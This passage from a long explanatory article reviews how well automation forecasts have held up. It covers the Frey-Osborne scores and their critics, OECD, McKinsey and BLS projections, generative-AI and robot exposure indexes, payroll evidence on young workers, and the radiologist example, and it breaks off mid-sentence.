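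Ten years after the original paper, the same two researchers reconsidered its bottlenecks to automation in the essay *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. The essay concluded that AI had weakened the social bottleneck for remote conversations, but that dealing with people in person and handling objects in cluttered surroundings were still hard to automate.

### Problems with the labels and the cut-off

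The whole estimate depends on 70 yes-or-no judgements, some of which Coelli and Borland found hard to explain. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O*NET listed 17 tasks for the occupation, including interviewing employees, advising managers and designing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland objected that AI could not interpret a company's records. That objection is much weaker now that language models routinely interpret documents. But the label meant that equipment available in 2013 could do all 17 tasks, which is still doubtful.

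The group was also told to assume that enough data was available. This was a problem because it in effect meant ignoring information gathering, which is a large part of many jobs. Of the thirteen professional and similar occupations that received a 1, twelve required at least an average amount of information gathering.

Coelli and Borland also checked whether the bottlenecks lowered an occupation's probability of automation, as intended. The creative and social characteristics did, but across the full list, occupations that required more finger and manual dexterity tended to have a higher probability of automation. So the model classified occupations mainly by how much creativity and social skill they required, and its scores barely reflected the difficulty of building a robot hand. This matters for the forecast because many of the jobs in the high-risk band were manual.

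The scores cluster near 0 and 1, with few in between, as tends to happen when a classifier is trained on a roughly even mix of ones and zeros. Frey and Osborne interpreted the gap as a plateau between two waves of automation, with progress slowing once machines had taken over the high-scoring occupations. The training mix is a simpler explanation, and the clusters contain no information about when jobs would be automated.

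The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of 0.7 as the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of employees at high risk using different cut-offs. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly above 47 percent because they left out the self-employed.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent |
| 0.6 | 60 percent |
| 0.7 | 48 percent |
| 0.8 | 43 percent |
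| 0.9 | 31 percent |
| 0.95 | 17 percent |

The same labels and classifier could have produced a headline figure of one in six US jobs at high risk, or nearly two in three.

### Why an OECD study arrived at 9 percent

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate in a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They argued that people with the same job title do different work. Bookkeeping clerks had a score of 0.98, for example, but only about a quarter of them did their jobs without any teamwork or face-to-face contact.

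Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They gave each American in the survey the Oxford score for their occupation and estimated how these scores varied with the reported tasks. They then used that relationship to predict a new score for each worker. In the United States, 9 percent of workers scored above 0.7.

Coelli and Borland traced most of the gap between the 47 percent estimate and a later estimate of 9 percent to survey data that sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurred the differences between detailed occupations. Many commentators have instead attributed the lower figure to looking at tasks rather than occupations. Suppose a group consists of two equally large occupations, with risk scores of 0.95 and 0.15. Counting by detailed occupation, half of the workers are at high risk. If the data record only the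 group, and the reported tasks explain little of the difference between the two occupations, everyone gets a score close to the average of 0.55. That is below the high-risk cut-off, so nobody is counted as at high risk, even though the machines are just as capable.

The 9 percent estimate is also not independent evidence, because its calculation started from the Oxford scores. If the original labels overstated what machines could do, the error carried over into the new scores. Workers in one occupation do different things, which is a good reason not to count a whole occupation as lost, but that doesn't make the 9 percent estimate reliable. In another OECD study, published in 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above the same cut-off of 0.7, and that a further 32 percent had a probability between 0.5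 and 0.7.

*Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019), written for an Oxford commission on technology in developing countries, concluded that further attempts to quantify exposure to automation held little promise. This seems fair for a single headline percentage, which depends heavily on the researcher's cut-off for high risk. But a ranking of occupations needs no cut-off and can be compared with what happened later.

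### McKinsey's 45 percent and less than 5 percent

McKinsey's *Four Fundamentals of Workplace Automation*, by Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi, estimated in November 2015 that existing technology could automate 45 percent of paid work activities in the United States, but could fully automate less than 5 percent of occupations. Although both figures appeared in the same article, critics have sometimes presented the second as a retreat from the first. McKinsey's *A Future That Works*, published in January 2017, gave similar estimates of about half of all work activities worldwide and, again, less than 5 percent of occupations.

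The figures measure different things and are easy to reconcile. In an economy with ten occupations of equal size, machines might be able to do 40 percent of the work in nine occupations and 90 percent in the tenth. They could then do 45 percent of all the work, but they could not fully take over any occupation. McKinsey also estimated that in about 60 percent of occupations, machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities.

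McKinsey's 5 percent and the Oxford 47 percent conflict, since both concern whole occupations and what technology makes possible. McKinsey assessed some 2,000 separate activities, and a single activity that machines can't do keeps an occupation from being fully automatable. The Oxford group judged each occupation as a whole, which makes it easier to overlook such an activity. It also counted an occupation as high risk once its score passed 0.7, without requiring certainty.

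The 2015 article forecast that if software came to understand ordinary language as well as a typical person, it could automate a further 13 percent of activities, for a total of 58 percent. Today's language models meet that condition. On adoption, the 2017 report forecast that half of the work activities of the time would be automated by about 2055, give or take twenty years, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

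### Whether the scores predicted employment

The Oxford paper did not forecast employment, but its scores would be more useful if high-scoring occupations grew more slowly. Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 occupations, using official figures for 2013 to 2018 and giving larger occupations more weight. They tested whether the scores helped explain which occupations did better than others, not whether the scores matched the actual changes.

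Employment grew by about 7.4 percent over the five years in high-risk occupations and by 10.9 percent in the rest. The gap was in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label. An occupation with a score of 1 grew by about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

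Coelli and Borland then added to their analysis the older division of work into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. The 6.6-point difference shrank to 2.7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, had grown by only about 1 percent, while jobs in the other three categories had grown by 11 or 12 percent. About 81 percent of workers in routine cognitive jobs were in the Oxford high-risk band, so the scores largely reflected a pattern economists already knew. Frey and Osborne had argued that the older approach was no longer adequate, but it predicted job growth better over those five years.

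Some predictions for individual occupations were far off. Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life, had a high-risk score, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

ITIF compared occupations' scores with their job losses from 2013 to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26. The scores therefore accounted for roughly 7 percent (0.26 squared) of the differences in job losses between occupations. Atkinson noted that the number of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4 percent, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9 percent.

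The pair makes the forecast look worse than the correlation does. A defender of the forecast could cite telemarketers, who had the highest score and whose number halved between 2008 and 2018. That example would be equally weak evidence, because government economists attribute most of the fall to caller ID and "do not call" registries. Atkinson's stronger point was that the US had added 16 million jobs since 2013, although this is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment more than against the Oxford paper.

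In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They could therefore compare the scores with reported levels of automation, and not only with employment.

Scholl and Hanson found that pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation, including the Oxford scores, together explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O*NET explained more than half, and once they included these, the vulnerability measures added almost nothing. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work, which would have been a sensible guess long before machine learning. The features associated with automation also stayed the same throughout the two decades,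 although they should have started to change if machine learning had begun to automate new kinds of work by 2019, as the Oxford paper predicted.

Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose workers or pay. In his summary, Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson mentions an important weakness in the data, which is that experts may have raised their standards for what counts as highly automated. If so, automation could have increased a great deal without changing the average rating. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to a later post, Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, reporting that five more years of data had made little difference to the results. Those years include the start of generative AI's spread, but probably too little of it to show whether the pattern has since changed.

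### The Bureau of Labor Statistics as a rival forecaster

BLS economists project employment from each occupation's past trend, the technology its employers are adopting, and expected growth in the population and the economy. Frey and Osborne noted that such projections assume normal technical progress and leave out breakthroughs. If they were right that a breakthrough was under way, BLS should have overestimated employment in the occupations most exposed to it.

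A 2022 study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes it possible to check such forecasts. It took 27 occupations that widely read works on automation had named as vulnerable and compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with the projections BLS had made a decade earlier. Earlier computing had probably had little effect on ten of them, such as janitors and interpreters. Older technology had already affected the other 17, such as cashiers and telemarketers. The totals leave out public relations specialists because comparable figures did not exist.

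| Occupations | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten newly exposed to AI and robots | 8.7 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Others, already affected by older computing | 7.1 percent | 2.7 percent |
| All of the above | 7.8 percent | 7.5 percent |
| All US jobs | 10.1 percent | 6.6 percent |

The occupations that were thought to be disappearing grew slightly faster than the workforce as a whole. The newly exposed occupations, where a breakthrough should have caused the most job losses, grew much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected.

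The projection for the whole group was close, at 7.8 percent against an actual 7.5, because two errors nearly cancelled out. BLS underestimated the first set of occupations by about 690,000 jobs and overestimated the second by about 790,000. Assuming no change in the group's share of all jobs would also have been more accurate than the BLS projection. That share was 20.7 percent in 2008 and 20.8 percent in 2018, while BLS had projected a fall to 20.2 percent.

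The misses were larger for single occupations. The table below shows some of the most striking ones alongside the Oxford scores. It also includes financial advisers, for whom the BLS projection was nearly perfect.

| Occupation | Oxford score | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 0.11 | −6 percent | −28 percent |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22 percent | +49 percent |
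| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −3 percent | −41 percent |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +18 percent | +32 percent |
| Personal financial advisers | 0.58 | +30 percent | +30 percent |
| Ticket and reservation agents | 0.61 | +8 percent | −21 percent |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11 percent | −51 percent |

BLS predicted the direction of change correctly in every row but one, but was often far off on its size. The Oxford scores were published halfway through the period and were not presented as forecasts of growth, but a student choosing a career might well have used them that way and concluded that reporting was much safer than interpreting. Newspapers then lost readers and advertising to the internet, while globalisation increased demand for translation, and neither development had much to do with whether a machine could do the job.

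The fall in the number of computer programmers shows how the figure for one job title can mislead people deciding whether to enter a field. BLS economists attribute most of the fall to companies moving work abroad. Over the same ten years, applications software engineering was one of the fastest-growing occupations in the country. The number of these engineers rose by 83 percent, while BLS had projected 34 percent.

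The Bureau of Labor Statistics study also examined how often occupations collapse. Of the 669 occupations that could be tracked from 1999 to 2018, 81 lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. These were mostly small occupations, and the 4.4 million jobs they lost equaled 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. That figure can't test the Oxford estimate, but it is a useful comparison for predictions that half of all jobs will vanish in twenty years, because it covers the two decades in which the internet reached nearly every office.

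Fairly old technology displaced most of the occupations that did collapse. The number of telephone operators fell by 90 percent, of typists and word processors by 80 percent and of data entry clerks by 66 percent, decades after the inventions that made their work unnecessary. Robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for sixteen years by 2018, but the number of maids and housekeepers had fallen by only 0.3 percent since 2008. Because the delays can be so long, steady employment up to 2018 doesn't rule out large losses later from machines that already existed.

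BLS projected that employment in the 27 occupations would grow by 1.6 percent from 2019 to 2029, less than half the rate for all jobs. It expected 20 percent more interpreters and 2 percent fewer customer service representatives. BLS made these projections before generative AI came into wide use, and the period they cover has three years left.

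## Forecasts from task scores for generative AI and robots since 2023

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published exposure scores for large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. They rated single tasks and added up the ratings, whereas Frey and Osborne's group had judged whole occupations. Many later researchers have used Eloundou's method. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes her group's scores as still the dominant benchmark.

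### How five tasks become one score

Researchers usually start with O*NET, which lists nearly 19,000 occupation-task pairs. For each pair, a rater decides whether AI could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as raters. A task gets 1 point if a general-purpose AI system alone could save that much time. It gets half a point if the saving would also require extra software, a connection to the company's own systems or the ability to interpret images. All other tasks get 0. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' points, which Mouchel and colleagues weight by each task's share of working time.

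The table scores an invented insurance claims clerk.

| Task | Share of time | What AI would need | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers | 20 percent | Nothing extra | 1 | 0.20 |
| Summarise documents | 10 percent | Nothing extra | 1 | 0.10 |
| Check claims against company records | 35 percent | Extra software | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Record payments | 15 percent | Extra software | 0.5 | 0.075 |
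| Inspect damaged property | 20 percent | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 percent | | | 0.55 |

The two tasks that need nothing extra take 30 percent of the clerk's time, so halving that time would save 15 percent. If the company had the extra software, halving the time spent on four of the five tasks would save 40 percent. A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI could do 55 percent of the clerk's work.

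The half point for tasks that need extra software is a convention, and changing it can reorder occupations if they differ in how much time goes to those tasks. If a copywriter spends 55 percent of the time on tasks that need nothing extra, a tutor spends 40 percent, and both spend 10 percent on tasks that need extra software, the copywriter scores higher whatever the weight.

| Points for tasks that need extra software | Claims clerk | Copywriter | Tutor | Clerk's rank |
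|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Third |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Second |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | First |

The clerk moves from last place to first although neither the job nor the technology has changed. Mouchel and colleagues likewise varied the credit given in the 2023 scores for tasks that need extra software or vision, then counted the Americans working in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

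Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet. They are right if the goal is to describe the present. But a forecaster could treat the weight as a prediction of how much of this software companies will have by, say, 2030, and anyone could check it later.

The scores also depend on the rater. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer AI models rate the tasks, the models put 12 to 24 percent of them in the half-point group, compared with 41 percent in the 2023 ratings. The researchers had also updated the instructions to describe a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software, so the change of rater may not explain the whole difference.

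Within the new ratings, the number of workers above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million when the researchers gave the models news reports, research abstracts and facts about each occupation's working conditions, and told them to break each task into steps. In the version that the researchers also fitted to data on actual AI use, court reporters scored 0.21, down from 0.96 on the 2023 benchmark, while paralegals scored 0.86, up from 0.53.

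The same researchers had earlier tested how stable such ratings are in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). When they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20 percent of the labels changed. When the models also received outside evidence, fewer than 1.6 percent did. A label that changes with the temperature is a weak basis for career advice, but a stable label is not necessarily accurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

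### What AI could do and what people use it for

Some newer scores use records of what people ask AI to do. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, published one based on conversations with its model, Claude. A task counts only if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it and its 2023 rating was at least half a point. It then receives between 0.5 and 1 point, depending on how often users hand over the whole task instead of working through it with Claude.

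Suppose people use Claude for two of the claims clerk's tasks. They write letters with it, which scores 0.5, and leave the summaries entirely to it, which scores 1. The clerk's score is then 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20, well below the 0.55 for what AI could do.

Real occupations show a similar gap. Steele and Cruz (2026) report in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the average score is 0.08 on Anthropic's measure. The average on the 2023 benchmark is about 0.35. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that about 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, have practically no measured AI use.

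A low usage score can mean that AI doesn't help with a job, that employers have been slow to adopt it or that workers use a different product. Lawyers, for example, often use specialised legal software that Anthropic's records don't cover. Steele and Cruz combined data from ChatGPT and Claude because they found that people use ChatGPT heavily for making decisions and finding information, while teaching and advising rank high among the uses of Claude. Usage scores are also not a fully independent check on the 2023 ratings, because Anthropic's formula gives no credit for a task that those ratings put at 0, however often people use Claude for it.

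### How far the indexes agree

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed the five most exposed occupations on each of seven indexes. The lists contain 34 different occupations, and only data entry keyers appear twice. Concierges are at the top of one index, genetic counsellors of another and cardiovascular technicians of a third.

The indexes also differ on which workers are at risk. Frey and Osborne's scores correlate at −0.56 with wages, so low-paid occupations tend to score high. The correlation is +0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores and +0.54 for an index by Edward Felten and colleagues, which compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires. Much of this reversal occurred because later researchers had a different technology in mind and no longer treated creative and social work as a bottleneck to automation.

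Top-five lists exaggerate the disagreement between indexes, because small differences in method can reorder occupations with nearly equal scores. The recent indexes agree much more closely on broad groups, and most put business, finance and computing near the top. Mouchel and colleagues' index has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the 2023 benchmark when both give half credit to tasks that need extra software, but only 0.54 when they give those tasks no credit. The indexes are therefore more useful for comparing broad fields than for choosing between two similar occupations.

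### An exposure index for robots

Language-model scores leave out most physical work, so a carpenter's low score is weak evidence of what robots might do. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, published in October 2026, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson present an index for robots. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, using 78 academic, industry and technical documents.

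A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O*NET, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged 20 ratings for each of the 832 capability-ability pairs, with the model answering as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. The sum of an ability's ratings measures how strongly it relates to robotics as a whole. An occupation's score is the average of these sums, weighted by how much each ability matters in the job. Manual dexterity, for example, relates closely to several robot capabilities, so it raises the scores of occupations that need a lot of it.

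Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators scored highest, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. Forklift drivers, heavy truck drivers and airline pilots were also in the top 20. University teachers of languages and politics were at the bottom, along with telemarketers, who had the highest score in the Oxford paper.

Sartor and colleagues compared their index with the language-model version of Felten's index. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average, so a score of 1 is well above average.

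| Job family | Robot exposure | Language-model exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transport and moving materials | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Factory production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Computing and mathematics | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

Across 22 job families, the two rankings are almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.93. This is partly because each score is a weighted average over the same 52 abilities, so more weight on an occupation's physical abilities means less on its mental ones. Few occupations can therefore score very high on both indexes, even if robots and language models together could eventually do most of the work.

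Sartor and colleagues call the index an upper bound on where robots could affect work. It leaves out cost, regulation and the limits of current machines, and it gives no timeline. It also treats capabilities separately, although many tasks need several at once. Sewing by hand, for example, requires seeing the fabric, holding it as it changes shape and controlling a needle, and a robot that can do each of these may still fail to do them together. Foxconn had this problem with screws and soft cables. Another 2026 index, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, rates physical tasks by what robots have already demonstrated, which makes it a better guide to the next few years.

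Sartor and colleagues checked the language-model scores against a separate study in which experienced workers judged whether they would accept what AI models produced for typical tasks in their field. Combining the acceptance rates with the share of tasks on which AI might save time, they estimated that models could complete 52 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics without human editing, and 12 percent in construction. Their ranking of job families was close to the one in Felten's index, with a correlation of 0.91. Law was an exception, because AI seemed applicable to 85 percent of legal tasks but workers accepted only half of the results. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, so current ones would do better.

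### Payroll records of young workers

Task scores seem to roughly identify the right kinds of work for AI. They would be more useful as forecasts if employment had also changed most where scores are highest. The best-known evidence of this pattern comes from *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers of payroll records covering millions of workers. The records run up to June 2026 and come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

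One study divided occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment among people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 is 81 percent), compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed groups, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

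Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. An accountant's exposure score is the same at 23 as at 50, so it could not have predicted this difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate brings to a job, than at replacing what people learn through practice. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

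The researchers describe these as patterns, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated a 16 percent decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. In the 2026 revision, these adjusted estimates still showed a decline but depended more on the exact method. This is a serious weakness, because without such an adjustment the gap could partly reflect which companies were shrinking.

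In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in public data. They calculated how much young people's employment changed in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. The relative decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs was about 16 percent in employers' records up to the end of 2025 and about 12 percent in a national household survey up to September 2026.

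The survey result depends heavily on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the gap shrank from 12 percent to about 2 percent, which could easily be chance. Even in the 12 percent estimate, the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, so most of the gap came from growth elsewhere.

Meng and Chen also applied their comparison to the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. Young workers' employment in the same industries fell behind by 15 to 18 percent each time, so exposed industries may simply be ones that hire fewer beginners during downturns. Older workers' employment in these industries also fell in the earlier downturns, but it seems to have held up in the recent episode.

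### Denmark, Yale and the graduates of 2026

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard could see which workers and firms used AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official monthly records up to December 2024. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* summarises the results. Employers encouraged 43 percent of these workers to use chatbots and prohibited only 6 percent from doing so. But users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the data rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent.

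Employment in early-career jobs fell in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a version of the same study, also found no effect on earnings or hours in early-career jobs. A researcher with only exposure scores might well have blamed AI for the decline.

This result has two limits. The records end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks unaided and before the American gap reached its present size. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect that reaches both. A firm without AI might lose customers to one that uses it, or might stop hiring beginners because it expects to adopt AI soon.

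The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measures how quickly the share of workers in each occupation has changed across the US labour market since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should fall, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that these shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI came into wide use. It found no visible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

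The Yale and Stanford findings can both be right. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them would equal about 0.6 percent of total employment. A change that small is easy to miss in a measure that covers everyone. The Stanford researchers report no widespread displacement.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either. This does not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job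 in a shop still counts as employed.

Studies of individual firms also conflict. Steele and Cruz describe an analysis of nearly 22,000 American firms in which those that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2 percent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused this, since even the heaviest spenders paid only about $33 a month per employee, and growing firms may simply buy more software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs.

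### Interest rates, remote work and timing

Researchers who doubt that AI explains the American gap often point to interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, which made borrowing more expensive for companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it persists after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Meng and Chen also tried to separate out the effect of interest rates and could not rule it out. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and mismatched skills.

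*The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that the two views are compatible, because the payroll studies isolate only the part of the weakness that varies with exposure to AI. A slow economy could explain why young people in general struggle to find work, while AI could explain why those in exposed occupations struggle more.

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI. Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home, so companies that went remote during the pandemic had a reason to hire fewer of them. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler of job advertisements and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, in which remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The Stanford gap remains after adjusting for remote work. But Lambert and Schindler found a correlation of 0.7 between the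 jobs people can do remotely and those AI can do, so small differences in method can change which factor appears responsible. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was related to remote work.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) places the start of the decline before November 2022, when hardly any employer could have replaced a beginner with a chatbot, so the timing is hard to explain by AI alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that young workers in exposed occupations had gained ground during the pandemic and by November 2022 had only returned to roughly their earlier position. They have since fallen below it. This answers the suggestion that the whole gap is a correction after the pandemic, but another cause could have started the decline and AI could have added to it later.

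Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reduced hiring, which is also how robots reduced employment in the German factories. Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, notes that firms in the New York Federal Reserve's surveys reported very few layoffs because of AI. But studies can divide the same decline differently between hiring and departures, depending on whether they include short jobs. Meng and Chen point out that someone who starts and leaves a job within three months counts as both a hire and a departure, without changing the number employed.

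In November 2026, Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, with a wave of AI layoffs delayed rather than avoided. That forecast runs until late 2027.

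## Radiologists and truck drivers

Exposure scores cover hundreds of occupations but rarely include dates. In the mid-2010s, prominent engineers and executives did predict when AI would read medical images better than radiologists and when self-driving vehicles would replace people who drive for a living, and most of the dates they gave have now passed.

### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

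At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though the podcast Data Skeptic also quotes him as saying "it might be ten years". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

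Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction in this statement from the advice. The prediction was about what AI would be able to do by 2021, or 2026 at the latest. The advice also depended on a forecast of employment, because there is no reason to stop training radiologists unless hospitals will want far fewer of them. Gans says neither of the two other AI researchers on stage objected. Some people in medicine agreed with Hinton. The Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes a warning from a paper in a leading radiology journal that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

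Hinton's longer deadline of ten years mattered to students. An American radiologist needs a four-year medical degree and then five or six years of specialist training, so someone who started medical school in 2016 would have qualified in 2025 or 2026, about when that deadline ran out.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies since 2016

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in ten years. The American College of Radiology reports growth of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, from Radiology Business, counts 38,306 radiologists in 2022, or 11.5 per 100,000 Americans, up from 11.1 in 2010.

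Official job counts are lower. An employer survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, while the bureau's *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 jobs for 2025. The 10 percent difference is weak evidence of a decline because the figures come from different series. The survey's standard error is also 5.2 percent, so sampling error alone could account for much of the gap.

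Radiologists' share of all doctors fell from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019. The decline started well before Hinton's speech, and the number of radiologists kept growing.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiologists' average pay was $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was about 10 percent. Another survey, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, puts the 2025 average at $571,000. A recruitment platform counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Some of these listings may be duplicates, but employers were clearly struggling to hire.

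Training programmes ignored Hinton's advice and offered about a third more places in 2025 than in 2010. If they had stopped accepting trainees in 2017, the last trainees would have qualified around 2022. About 2.5 percent of radiologists leave the profession each year, so by 2026 the country would have had roughly 10 percent fewer radiologists than in 2022. Radiologists' caseloads grew 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

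### How well AI reads images

Hinton's forecast of what AI could do was much more accurate than the employment forecast behind his advice. In 2017, a year after the speech, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models.

Most of these models perform one task on one type of scan, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the total but cover only a minority of American imaging. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developers did not use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that misidentified surgical staples as bleeding.

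Software that does well in laboratory tests may not help in clinics, as breast screening has shown. American regulators approved an earlier generation of software for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. It had done well in trials, but a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it performed 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancers.

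The newer software has passed a far more demanding test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images.

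Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. This measure, called sensitivity, divides the cancers found at screening by those plus the "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose later, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the number found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. The two sets of numbers fit together, apart from rounding:

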